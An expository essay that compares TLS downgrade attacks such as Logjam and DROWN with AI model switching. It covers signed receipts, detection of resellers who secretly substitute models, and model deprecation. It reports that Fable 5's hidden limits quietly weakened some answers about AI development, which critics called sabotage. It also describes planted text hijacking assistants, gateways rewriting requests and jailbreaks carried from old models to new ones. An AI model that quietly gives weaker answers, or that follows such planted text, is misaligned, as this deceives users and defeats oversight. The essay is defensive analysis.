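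TLS 1.0 and 1.1 used two hashes, MD5 and SHA-1, together in the Finished check. Defeating both would take about 2⁷⁷ attempts, 275 billion times as many as defeating MD5 alone, and Bhargavan and Leurent did not carry out this attack. They demonstrated an attack on TLS 1.2, where some programs still accepted signatures made with MD5. A 48-core machine found the filler blocks in an hour, and the attacker could then pose as the client to another server.

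Signing more of the conversation does not help if the hash is weak. The server's signature in TLS 1.2 omits the name of the cipher suite, which made the Logjam attack possible, but it also leaves an attacker no room to insert the extra data needed for a hash collision. The seventh draft of TLS 1.3 made the server sign the whole handshake but still allowed MD5, a weak hash. Bhargavan and Leurent built a prototype of that draft and showed that a man in the middle could take over the connection. The next draft dropped MD5 signatures.

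The current rules are in Rescorla (2026), *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*. The IETF published it as RFC 9846 in July 2026 to replace RFC 8446, the original TLS 1.3 specification. It also supersedes the TLS 1.2 specification. The revision is small and keeps the version number, but it forbids connections that use TLS 1.0 or 1.1.

In TLS 1.3, the server signs a hash of everything the two sides have sent so far:

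signature = sign(label, Hash(all handshake messages up to this point))

The hash covers the client's list of suites and the server's choice. If an attacker edits the list, the client's hash differs from the one the server signed, and the client ends the connection. The server signs with the long-term key from its certificate, so weakening the key exchange doesn't help the attacker forge the signature. Rescorla also bans MD5 and SHA-1 from these signatures. The Finished value is as long as the full hash in TLS 1.3, but was normally only 12 bytes in TLS 1.2.

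This signature protects only connections that use TLS 1.3. An attacker could delete version 1.3 from the client's list to make the server choose TLS 1.2, whose signature covers less of the conversation. A server that supports TLS 1.3 but chooses TLS 1.2 must therefore put a warning in the last 8 bytes of its random number. The warning is "DOWNGRD" in ASCII, followed by a byte with the value 1. A client that supports TLS 1.3 closes the connection if it finds this warning. The attacker can't remove it, because the server's signature in TLS 1.2 covers the random numbers. A false alarm occurs only when a random number happens to end in those 8 bytes, about once in 18 billion billion connections.

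The warning doesn't protect connections that use the older RSA key exchange, because the server doesn't sign the random numbers and an attacker can change them. Rescorla also notes that many TLS 1.2 programs don't follow the rule, which was introduced after the TLS 1.2 specification.

### What a record of the model choice should cover

For an AI service, the equivalent of the TLS 1.3 signature would be a receipt that the provider signs for each answer:

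receipt = sign(Hash(request, model requested, model that answered, reason for any switch, answer))

Logjam was possible because the server's signature left out one item. Each part of the receipt similarly prevents a particular problem.

| Part of the receipt | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Request | A gateway could attach a genuine receipt from a different request |
| Model requested | A gateway could order a cheaper model than the customer did |
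| Model that answered | A gateway could hide a switch that the provider made |
| Reason for any switch | The customer couldn't tell a safety fallback from a cost saving |
| Answer | A gateway could keep the receipt and replace the answer |

The customer would compare the receipt with its own copy of the request. A difference would mean that someone had changed the request on the way. If the two matched but a model other than the one requested had answered, the provider would have made the switch itself, and its reason for doing so would help the customer decide whether to accept the answer.

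### Labels in use today

Anthropic already gives developers most of this information through the model's name, the fallback marker and the usage record, but these are plain labels.

Some switches were harder to see when Fable 5 came out in June. According to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), if a developer was streaming the answer and the classifier declined before any text arrived, the stream began with the second model's answer. The guide called this retry "invisible" because the stream contained no marker for it. Developers could still find the switch in the model's name and in the usage record at the end.

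According to Anthropic's current documentation, such a stream now opens with the second model's name and a marker. The marker also gives the category of the refusal, which the June version did not include. The marker works a little like the warning value in TLS 1.3, since it lets the client detect that it did not get its first choice.

Software that reads the model label only in a stream's opening message can still record the wrong model. That message names the first model, so the record will be wrong if the first model refuses partway through and another takes over.

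Researchers who test models also need an accurate record, because a score for Fable 5 may partly reflect answers from Opus 4.8. According to *Fallbacks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the institute's testing tool Inspect logs both the model the researcher requested and the model that answered, and counts the switches in each test item. It also detects later turns that go straight to the second model without a marker.

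Inspect may not log the reason for a model switch. UK AISI's page describes the refusal category as unavailable when a fallback succeeds, but Anthropic's current marker includes it, so the page may be out of date. Refusals without a fallback can also mislead researchers, because by default Inspect usually scores a refused test item as zero, the same as a failed task. Researchers can configure Inspect to report an error instead, to avoid mistaking a safeguard for a lack of ability.

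These labels are useful as long as every company that handles them is honest. Anthropic's documentation doesn't describe a signature on the model's name or the marker. A gateway can therefore delete the marker and change the name before passing the answer on.

### Signing the labels

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a way to add signatures to existing AI services. The customer's software asks for a receipt and includes a fresh random number, which helps it detect a reused receipt. The service hashes the request and the answer, signs the two hashes together and attaches the result. The customer then checks the signature against its own copies of the request and answer. Requests and responses normally include a model's name, so the signature also covers both names.

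Gateways sometimes change a request for legitimate reasons, such as to add a tracking number, so the customer can choose which fields the signature must cover. The receipt also records which of those fields were missing from the original request, so a gateway can't add one undetected. If a trusted gateway has to make larger changes, it signs its own receipt for them, and the customer can follow the chain of receipts.

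Streams need more than one signature at the end, because someone might cut the stream short. In AEX, each piece of the answer adds to a running hash:

new hash = Hash(previous hash, Hash(position, next piece))

If someone removes, moves or changes a piece, every later hash changes. The service can sign the running hash at intervals, so the customer can verify what has arrived even if the rest never does.

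A gateway could also delete the request for a receipt, much as an attacker strips the offer of encryption from a mail connection. Guan lets the customer mark the receipt as required, in which case a service that can't provide one should return an error. A dishonest gateway can delete that mark too. The customer's software therefore has to reject any answer without a valid receipt and get the provider's public key from a source the gateway doesn't control.

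Guan built a working prototype and tested it in a simulation with a gateway and a provider. The design uses a signature to let the customer trace the model label to the provider, but it does not prove which model's weights produced the answer or that the signer was honest.

### Preserved thinking

Anthropic binds its models' reasoning to the rest of the conversation, mainly for its own protection. The models can reason before they answer, and the service gives developers this reasoning in encrypted blocks to send back with the next message. Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* explains that a user could edit the earlier conversation to make Claude decrypt and print the reasoning. Other developers could then train their own models on it without Anthropic's permission.

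The service now checks that the instructions, tools and messages before each block are the same as when the model wrote it. If they differ, it returns an error, or drops the reasoning if the developer has chosen that option. The check applies to all developer accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026.

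The service also prevents the permitted fallback models from reading the reasoning of the model that refused, according to Anthropic's developer page of the same name. This makes a fallback less useful to an attacker, because the second model can't take over a plan that the more capable model has worked out but not yet written in its answer.

The check gives customers little protection. Suppose a gateway changes "use only the approved files" to "use any files" in a customer's first message, and makes the same change every time it forwards the conversation. Anthropic never sees the original, so the messages it receives match and the check succeeds. TLS catches this kind of tampering because the client compares the server's record with its own, but here only the provider makes a comparison.

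### Detecting a substituted model

If the provider or gateway doesn't supply a trustworthy record, a customer can try to identify the model from its answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a dishonest company could save money by substituting a smaller model or a compressed copy of the advertised one. To make the substitution harder to detect, the company could use the advertised model only for questions it recognises as tests, or mix answers from both models.

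Some unofficial resellers do substitute other models for the ones they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested 24 models sold through such resellers. Eleven failed a test that identifies models by their answers, and another three differed substantially from the official versions. Some answers sold as GPT-5 more closely resembled those of GLM-4 or DeepSeek-V3. Guan reports that the same study found 17 such resellers mentioned in 187 research papers, so the substitutions may have affected published results.

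Detection is harder when a company replaces only some of the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests for this using text alone. The auditor runs its own copy of the advertised model and measures how surprising each answer is to it:

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

An unlikely word adds more surprise than a likely one, and an answer counts as suspicious if its surprise score, z, is above 3. Honest companies run the same model with different settings, which can make all its answers somewhat more or less surprising. The auditor first adjusts for this across the whole batch, then checks whether more answers remain suspicious than honest variation would explain.

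The researchers tried 16 combinations of a substitute model and a type of request. The table shows how often an audit of 200 requests detected the substitution.

| Share of answers replaced | Least detectable combination | Median | Most detectable combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 55% | 96% |
| 10% | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| 25% | 7% | 100% | 100% |

An audit cost less than 16 cents in charges and took a few minutes of computing. The researchers also audited 26 services that appeared honest, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent for each. Two earlier methods, calibrated on the same range of honest settings, detected none of the 10 per cent substitutions.

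The hardest substitute to detect was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the advertised Qwen3.8-27B, running on its developer's own platform with ordinary settings. Even with 400 requests instead of 200, the audit detected none of the 10 per cent substitutions. When another company ran the older model, an audit of 200 requests detected it 69 per cent of the time. This weakness matters for safety because an older model from the same family is a natural substitute and may have weaker safeguards.

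API-TAIL also requires the advertised model's weights, which are public for Qwen and Gemma, the two models in the tests, but not for Claude or GPT-6. Customers therefore can't run this kind of audit on Claude or GPT-6, but Anthropic or OpenAI could run it on companies that resell their models.

Another method, in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), estimates how many requests an auditor needs:

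requests needed = ln(1/δ) ÷ (ε × q)

Here ε is the share of answers that come from the substitute, q is the chance that the auditor can detect such an answer, and δ is the acceptable risk of missing the substitution. If ε is 10 per cent, q is one half and δ is 5 per cent, the auditor needs about 60 requests. If the company replaces only 1 per cent of the answers, the auditor needs about 600. When the substitute was a compressed copy of the right model, q varied with the model and the test questions.

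Audits of this kind are suited to catching a company that cheats regularly to save money. They are of little use against a downgrade that affects one conversation, such as a switch caused by planted text. One unusual answer is weak evidence, and the harm may be done before anyone collects 200 more.

### Proving which model ran

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can isolate a program from the rest of the machine and sign a hash of the software running there. A customer can compare that hash with a published one. The signed hash is stronger evidence than a provider's own label because the chip produces the signature, but the customer has to trust the chip's maker.

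*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* considers protected environments a promising way to prove which model ran, but providers have to adopt them. Speed is another obstacle. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) notes that these environments have much less computing power than the graphics processors that normally run large models. It proposes leaving the heavy calculations on the graphics processor and checking the results in the protected environment, which requires moving data between the two throughout the generation of an answer.

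A provider could instead supply a mathematical proof that it ran the model correctly. The same researchers describe the general cryptographic methods as prohibitively slow for large models. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much faster scheme, which ties the calculation to a tag that no longer matches if someone tampers with the calculation. With LLaMA2, a model from 2023, producing the proof added 0.97 per cent to the running time. Checking it took another 0.12 per cent and doesn't require the customer to rerun the model.

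*FlashProve-Next* (2026) has a more ambitious goal, in which the provider would publish a commitment, a kind of sealed fingerprint, to its weights, hidden instructions and rules for choosing words. Each answer would come with a proof that this configuration had produced it, which anyone could check on an ordinary computer without learning the weights. The proof would tolerate a small share of mismatched calculations and words, because normal hardware doesn't give exactly repeatable results.

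With such a proof, customers could detect an undisclosed change of model but could not see the contents of the sealed configuration. A provider could therefore commit to hidden instructions that customers would object to and then prove it had followed them.

### The hidden limits on Fable 5

An accurate record of which model answered can still miss limits placed on that model, as the dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026 shows. Anthropic's hidden limits made some answers about AI development less helpful, but users who asked for Fable 5 still got answers from it. A signed receipt would have correctly named Fable 5 and recorded no switch.

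To cover this case, the receipt would need another entry recording any safeguard that changed the answer. Only the provider knows when that happens, and in June Anthropic had chosen not to tell users. The kind of proof *FlashProve-Next* aims for would not have exposed the limits either if Anthropic had included them in its commitment.

Testing from outside would also have been difficult. Anthropic estimated that the limits affected 0.03 per cent of traffic. Even if every limited answer had been recognisable, an auditor sending typical requests would have needed about 10,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. The auditor could have sent only requests about AI development, but would have had no unrestricted copy of Fable 5 to help distinguish a deliberate limit from an ordinary mistake.

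Many of the critics Goldman quotes objected to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, complained of losing access "in an under the table fashion". Others thought the limits themselves were wrong, so a visible notice would not have satisfied them. Jeremy Howard, the head of the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging everyone else's.

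One argument for some secrecy is that if a notice appears whenever a safeguard acts, someone trying to evade the safeguard can reword a request until the notice disappears. Anthropic nevertheless gave up the secrecy and warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

Anthropic's instructions to developers reflect the change. The guide by Bricken and colleagues, from the day of the release, listed three categories of refusal, none of which covered AI development. The current documentation has a category for it, and the marker after a fallback includes that category. Users can now see when a switch happens, but they still depend on Anthropic to report it.

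### Whom a signed record protects

Transcript binding does not protect against a user who sends a harmful request in their own words, because nobody has altered the message. If the wording steered a router to a model with weak safeguards, the receipt would still be accurate.

A check can catch a hostile user only if they have altered something the provider wrote. For example, a user might edit the model's earlier answers so that it seems to have already agreed to help. Preserved thinking would detect the edit if a block of reasoning came after it. But the user can still send the edited conversation by leaving out the reasoning, so the check protects the reasoning more than it protects the model from being misled.

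A signed record would help these people and companies:

- Customers of a dishonest gateway could detect a changed request, a substituted model or an altered answer. They benefit most, because the provider is honest and can sign the truth.
- A provider could show that it had not written an answer that a gateway sold under its name.
- Researchers could show which model had produced their results, even if they had used a reseller.
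- Customers of a dishonest provider would have a signed statement to use against it if the truth came out later. The signature would not reveal the lie by itself.
- Users who met planted text would learn that the model had changed and which category of safeguard had caused it. They would not learn whether someone had planted the text deliberately, because the user's own software had sent the file and the request would match.

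For most customers, when their software checks a receipt matters as much as the signature on it. TLS normally finishes its checks before the client sends any private data. A receipt for an AI answer can arrive only after the customer has sent the request, so it can't keep that request from reaching a dishonest gateway or the wrong model. It can still prevent harm if the software waits for the check before using the answer. A coding agent that runs each command as it arrives loses that protection, much as browsers did when they used TLS False Start to send data before the handshake was complete.

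## Removing old models and old options

An attacker can't push a client and a server into an option that neither still supports. TLS engineers have removed many weak versions and algorithms, usually more than a decade after better ones became available. AI companies can withdraw old models too, but they don't control every copy of some models, and an old model is sometimes the safest one to keep.

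### How long weak options lasted in TLS

The table shows how long the IETF took to ban each old version of the protocol after its successor appeared.

| Version | Successor appeared | IETF ban | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL 2.0 | 1996 | March 2011 | 15 |
| SSL 3.0 | 1999 | June 2015 | 16 |
| TLS 1.0 | 2006 | March 2021 | 15 |
| TLS 1.1 | 2008 | March 2021 | 13 |

*Deprecating Secure Sockets Layer Version 3.0* (Barnes, Thomson and colleagues, 2015) explains why engineers could not simply repair SSL 3.0. TLS fixed several of the same flaws through extensions, which are optional additions to the opening messages. SSL 3.0 does not support extensions, so it could not use these fixes. POODLE had broken SSL 3.0's block encryption, and the only widely used alternative, a cipher called RC4, also had serious flaws.

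TLS 1.0 and 1.1 were in better condition, since engineers had found ways around the known attacks. The IETF banned them partly because of future attacks. Once new software libraries dropped the old versions, there might be nobody to fix the next flaw in the old libraries. Supporting four versions at once also made configuration mistakes more likely. The IETF conceded that its ban would cut off systems that could not use TLS 1.2, and it left operators to take that into account when deciding how fast to act. In Dark Reading's *SSL Drowns in Yet Another Serious Security Flaw*, Bruce Schneier said that security and compatibility keep conflicting because "everyone wants backwards compatibility".

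Export-grade algorithms also outlasted their purpose. They include the 512-bit keys that Logjam and FREAK exploited and, according to Alashwali and Rasmussen, ciphers with keys of at most 40 bits. The suites that Aviram banned from TLS 1.2 in July 2026 still include several export-grade ones.

TLS 1.3 replaced the old list of cipher suites with a short new one. Rescorla lists five suites for it, whereas Aviram lists about 60 in TLS 1.2 for just one little-used kind of key exchange. The number fell partly because a suite in TLS 1.3 no longer specifies the key exchange. But the designers also removed every cipher they considered outdated and replaced primes chosen by the server with a few approved ones.

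Banning a protocol doesn't remove it from machines that are already running. In early 2016, five years after the ban on SSL 2.0, about 6 million encrypted web servers, 17 per cent of the total, still accepted it. Few people worried, according to CIO's *New TLS decryption attack affects one in three servers*, because modern browsers never used SSL 2.0.

### How DROWN harmed people who never used the old option

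*DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) showed that a server's support for SSL 2.0 could expose connections made with TLS 1.2. The attack targets the secret that the client encrypts in RSA key exchange. An attacker who intercepts the encrypted secret can't read it, but can multiply it while it is still encrypted. When a server decrypts the result, it checks that the number has a particular form. If the attacker can tell whether the check succeeded, each success narrows the range in which the secret can lie.

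In an invented example with small numbers, the arithmetic wraps round at 1,000, a well-formed number lies between 200 and 299, and the secret is 243. The attacker multiplies the secret by 2, 3 and 4, which gives 486, 729 and 972, all malformed. Multiplying by 5 gives 1,215, which wraps round to 215 and is well formed. The attacker sees only whether each check succeeded, but can work out that five times the secret lies between 1,200 and 1,299, so the secret is between 240 and 259. That leaves 20 candidates instead of 100.

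Bleichenbacher published this method in 1998. TLS servers defend against it by replacing a malformed secret with a random one and carrying on as usual, so that the attacker can't tell the difference. In SSL 2.0, the same defence gives the answer away:

1. The attacker records about 1,000 TLS connections that use RSA key exchange. The clients behave normally and never use SSL 2.0.
2. The attacker alters one of the encrypted secrets and sends it to a server that accepts SSL 2.0 and has the same RSA key. The attacker asks for export-grade encryption.
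3. The server replies at once, using an encryption key with only 40 secret bits. The attacker finds those bits by trying all the possibilities, about a trillion.
4. The attacker sends the same altered secret again. If it was well formed, the server uses the same 40 bits as before. If it was malformed, the server makes up new ones.
5. After about 40,000 connections to the server, the attacker can decrypt one of the 1,000 recorded connections.

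Decrypting one connection in a thousand is enough if that connection contains a password. The calculation took under 8 hours on rented computers and cost $440. A faster version exploited a bug present in OpenSSL from 1998 to early 2015. It took less than a minute on one processor core, so an attacker could use it during a live handshake.

Organisations often use one key for several machines, so a neglected mail server that still accepted SSL 2.0 could put visitors to a well-run website at risk. The table shows how many servers accepted SSL 2.0 themselves and how many Aviram and colleagues found to be vulnerable when they included shared keys.

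| Servers | Accepted SSL 2.0 | Vulnerable to DROWN |
|---|---|---|
| All encrypted websites | 17% | 33% |
| Encrypted websites with certificates that browsers trust | 10% | 22% |
| Encrypted sites among the million most popular domains | 13% | 25% |
| Mail servers on the standard port | 28% | 50% |

Nearly half of the 11.4 million vulnerable web servers did not accept SSL 2.0. Mail servers were the worst group, probably because many operators had left every old option on, assuming that bad encryption was better than none.

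The slower version of DROWN isn't a downgrade attack under the formal definition. Nobody interferes with the victim's handshake, both Finished checks succeed, and the client and server use the mode they would have chosen anyway. The faster version includes a downgrade because the attacker can make the client use RSA key exchange when the server would have preferred another method.

Attackers may also be able to use an option that has been switched off but not removed. In 2010, OpenSSL's developers meant to disable SSL 2.0 by default, so they deleted its cipher suites from the list that servers offered. But they left the code in place, and a bug let a client select a suite that the server hadn't offered. After the DROWN attack, OpenSSL made it impossible to configure a vulnerable server.

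RSA key exchange itself lasted another ten years in TLS 1.2, until Aviram's ban in 2026. He notes that new variants of Bleichenbacher's attack appear every few years because the defence is hard to program correctly, and that one vulnerable machine endangers every other machine that uses the same key. TLS 1.3 never used RSA key exchange, but Rescorla warns that if a server still supports it for older versions, an attacker may be able to impersonate that server on TLS 1.3 connections.

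### What two models might share

Two models in one service may share account permissions, tools, files and conversation history, though they don't normally share a cryptographic key. Any of these shared resources could allow a weakly safeguarded model to endanger people who never use it.

Account permissions are the closest match to DROWN's key. Suppose a company runs ten assistants that all use the same password for its customer database. Nine run on a recent model, and planted text has a 0.2 per cent chance of taking over each of them in a given month. The tenth sorts incoming email on an old model, with a 5 per cent chance. These numbers are invented. If the takeovers are independent, then

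chance that someone takes over at least one assistant = 1 − 0.998⁹ × 0.95

which is 6.7 per cent a month. With the recent model in all ten, the chance would be 2.0 per cent. The single old assistant accounts for most of the danger to the database, including the records of customers who only ever deal with the other nine.

An attack on one model can affect another through the conversation history. If planted text leads an older model to write that the user has approved access to a folder, that statement stays in the conversation when the user switches back to a newer model. Anthropic's check on preserved thinking would not flag the statement, because nobody has edited the record. A shared file or a memory that carries over between conversations could also spread the false statement to conversations that never involved the older model.

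Models from the same company may also share weaknesses. An attacker could develop jailbreaks on an old model and use them against a newer one, much as DROWN used an old server to decrypt new connections. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 give some evidence of this. On the most severe biology requests, jailbreaks written for earlier GPT models still worked fairly often on Luna, though rarely on Astra. Removing the old model would help only if jailbreaks were harder to develop on the new one.

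The alternative to removing an old protocol version is to stop sharing keys between versions. Aviram and colleagues conclude that each key should serve only one purpose, but they found no widely supported way to tie a certificate to one version of the protocol. A certificate can include a field that restricts how its key may be used, but Rescorla says many clients ignore it.

An AI service has an easier task, because one operator often controls both the models and the accounts they use. In the example, the email assistant could have its own password that gives access only to the records it needs, and the database could enforce that limit whatever query the model sent. Conversation history is harder to separate, because a fallback model needs the earlier messages to continue the conversation.

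### GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT without notice on the day it launched GPT-5 (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). When users opened an old conversation, ChatGPT continued it with the nearest GPT-5 equivalent.

Many users objected, most often to the loss of GPT-4o. One said that GPT-5 might be better at reasoning and programming, but that some people relied on GPT-4o for creative work, role play and "emotional nuance". The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore it for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users could select it again, and Altman promised plenty of notice before any future withdrawal.

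There was a safety case for removing GPT-4o. A week earlier, OpenAI had written that the model had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependence. Clinicians later judged GPT-5 better in conversations about mental health. But Willison also reports that Casey Fiesler, a professor who studies technology ethics, pointed out that losing a model without warning could hurt someone who already relies on it for personal advice. Sudden withdrawal may therefore do the most harm to the users who would gain most from better safeguards.

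This conflict hardly arises in TLS. Once a browser and server can both use TLS 1.3, the user sees the same web page as before and has no reason to miss TLS 1.0. A new AI model gives different answers from the old one, so even a better model may not be able to replace it for a particular purpose. Advance notice of the removal helps people prepare, but it doesn't give them an equivalent model.

Researchers may also need an old model to check a published result that it produced. *RerouteGuard*, for example, used GPT-4o as the expensive model in its safety tests of routers. If GPT-4o became unavailable, other researchers could repeat the method with a newer model, but they could not tell whether a different result came from the change of model or from a mistake in the original study. A company could meet this need at little risk by keeping an old model available to researchers but not to the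 public.

OpenAI's withdrawal was also incomplete. GPT-4o remained available to developers, and Willison expected some users to move to other companies' chat applications that used it. Like OpenSSL in 2010, OpenAI removed the option from a menu but left it working. A withdrawn model can stay reachable through a developer's account, a fallback list or a switch to it when a user reaches a usage limit. When OpenAI removed the router that chose between models for ChatGPT's free users, it left the fast model in place.

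### Weights that are already public

A company can stop serving a model, but it can't recall weights it has published. Anyone who downloaded Mixtral or Mistral 7B can keep running it without the outside checks a service would add.

Old TLS software survives on people's machines too, but it can use an old protocol only if the other side of the connection accepts it. Barnes and colleagues require any client or server that receives an offer of SSL 3.0 to send an alert and close the connection. Removal can work in TLS without reaching every machine because only one side of a connection has to comply, whereas someone with a downloaded model can run it without anyone else's agreement.

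Removing such a model from a service therefore changes little for an attacker. If the attacker can get the same answer from a copy at home, the usefulness term u in the expected-harm formula is close to zero whether or not the service keeps the model. The term may be somewhat higher for an attacker without a suitable computer, but a gateway may offer the same model for a small fee.

Removing a poorly safeguarded model from a router protects the service's users even if thousands of copies exist elsewhere. An attacker who plants text for a victim's assistant to read can't make the assistant use the attacker's own copy. Removal also protects people in distress who use a chatbot, because the harm in that case comes from the model the service chose.

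For models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, the most important decision is whether to publish the weights, because a company that later discovers a dangerous ability in a published model can only improve the next one. TLS engineers, by contrast, could ban an algorithm years after its release and still prevent most of its later use.

### Old models as safe destinations

Removing an old model can also remove a safeguard. For example, cybersecurity requests that are flagged on Anthropic's newer models go to Opus 4.8. No old version of TLS has a similar role.

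If Anthropic retired Opus 4.8 without naming a replacement, Opus 5 would have no permitted fallback, and its flagged requests would end in refusals. Sending those requests to a newer model would let users still get answers but might give attackers more useful help.

In the earlier classifier example, 90 of the 2,088 flagged requests were harmful. Suppose the old model answers 20 per cent of the harmful requests, with answers that have a usefulness of 5, while a newer model answers only 10 per cent, but with a usefulness of 40. All these figures are invented.

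| What happens to flagged requests | Expected harm | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Old model answers | 90 | Few |
| Newer model answers | 360 | Few |
| Service refuses all of them | 0 | 1,998 |

The newer model refuses harmful requests more reliably, but routing queries to it instead of the old model quadruples the expected harm. Without the old model, the operator must either accept that increase or turn away about 2,000 honest users.

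This argument holds only where lower capability limits the damage. Capability often matters little in attacks that use planted text, and Opus 4.8 is the weaker option against them because it did worse than Opus 5 on Gray Swan's test. An operator could therefore keep Opus 4.8 for requests that a user has typed and exclude it from conversations that contain outside material.

The case for keeping an old model also weakens with time. Attackers have longer to find jailbreaks for it, though the harm it can add tends to fall because its answers stay the same while free alternatives improve. The next small model may be just as limited in the dangerous area and have better safeguards. A company could design such a model to receive flagged requests, then retire the old one without losing the protection.

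### Keeping the model and renewing its safeguards

A company can make an old model safer without removing it. It can add new safety classifiers and shared filters, limit the model's permissions, or route certain conversations to other models. In September 2025, OpenAI began routing sensitive ChatGPT conversations away from GPT-4o, while users could still use the old model for most purposes.

A company can also update outside checks to handle attacks that nobody knew of when it trained the model. For example, it can train a classifier to recognise a new jailbreak without changing the model's weights. Researchers can then keep studying the same model, provided they can switch the classifier off or at least see when it has acted.

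A company can go further and retrain the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5 Instant between August and October 2025. Its answers on mental health improved greatly while its name stayed the same, but retraining changes a model that people depend on. Users may lose a manner they valued, and researchers lose the fixed version used in an earlier study. To satisfy both groups, the company would have to keep the original as well.

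Some weaknesses may be impossible to fix from outside the model, as they were in SSL 3.0. If a model tends to follow instructions in any document it reads, a filter can remove the planted instructions it detects, but the model may still follow those it misses. Limits on permissions are more dependable here because they restrict what the model can do after an attack succeeds, though they also make it less useful for work that needs those permissions.

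Retesting a model costs money for as long as it stays in service. At about 2,000 test requests per model and category, testing ten models in three categories takes 60,000 requests, and another round is needed after every important new attack. Retiring five of the models would halve the work. The IETF made a similar argument about TLS 1.0 and 1.1, noting that future flaws might not be fixed even though the known ones had remedies.

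A company cannot update the safeguards in a copy of a model that someone has already downloaded. It can publish improved weights and persuade honest users to adopt them, but a hostile user will keep the old ones.
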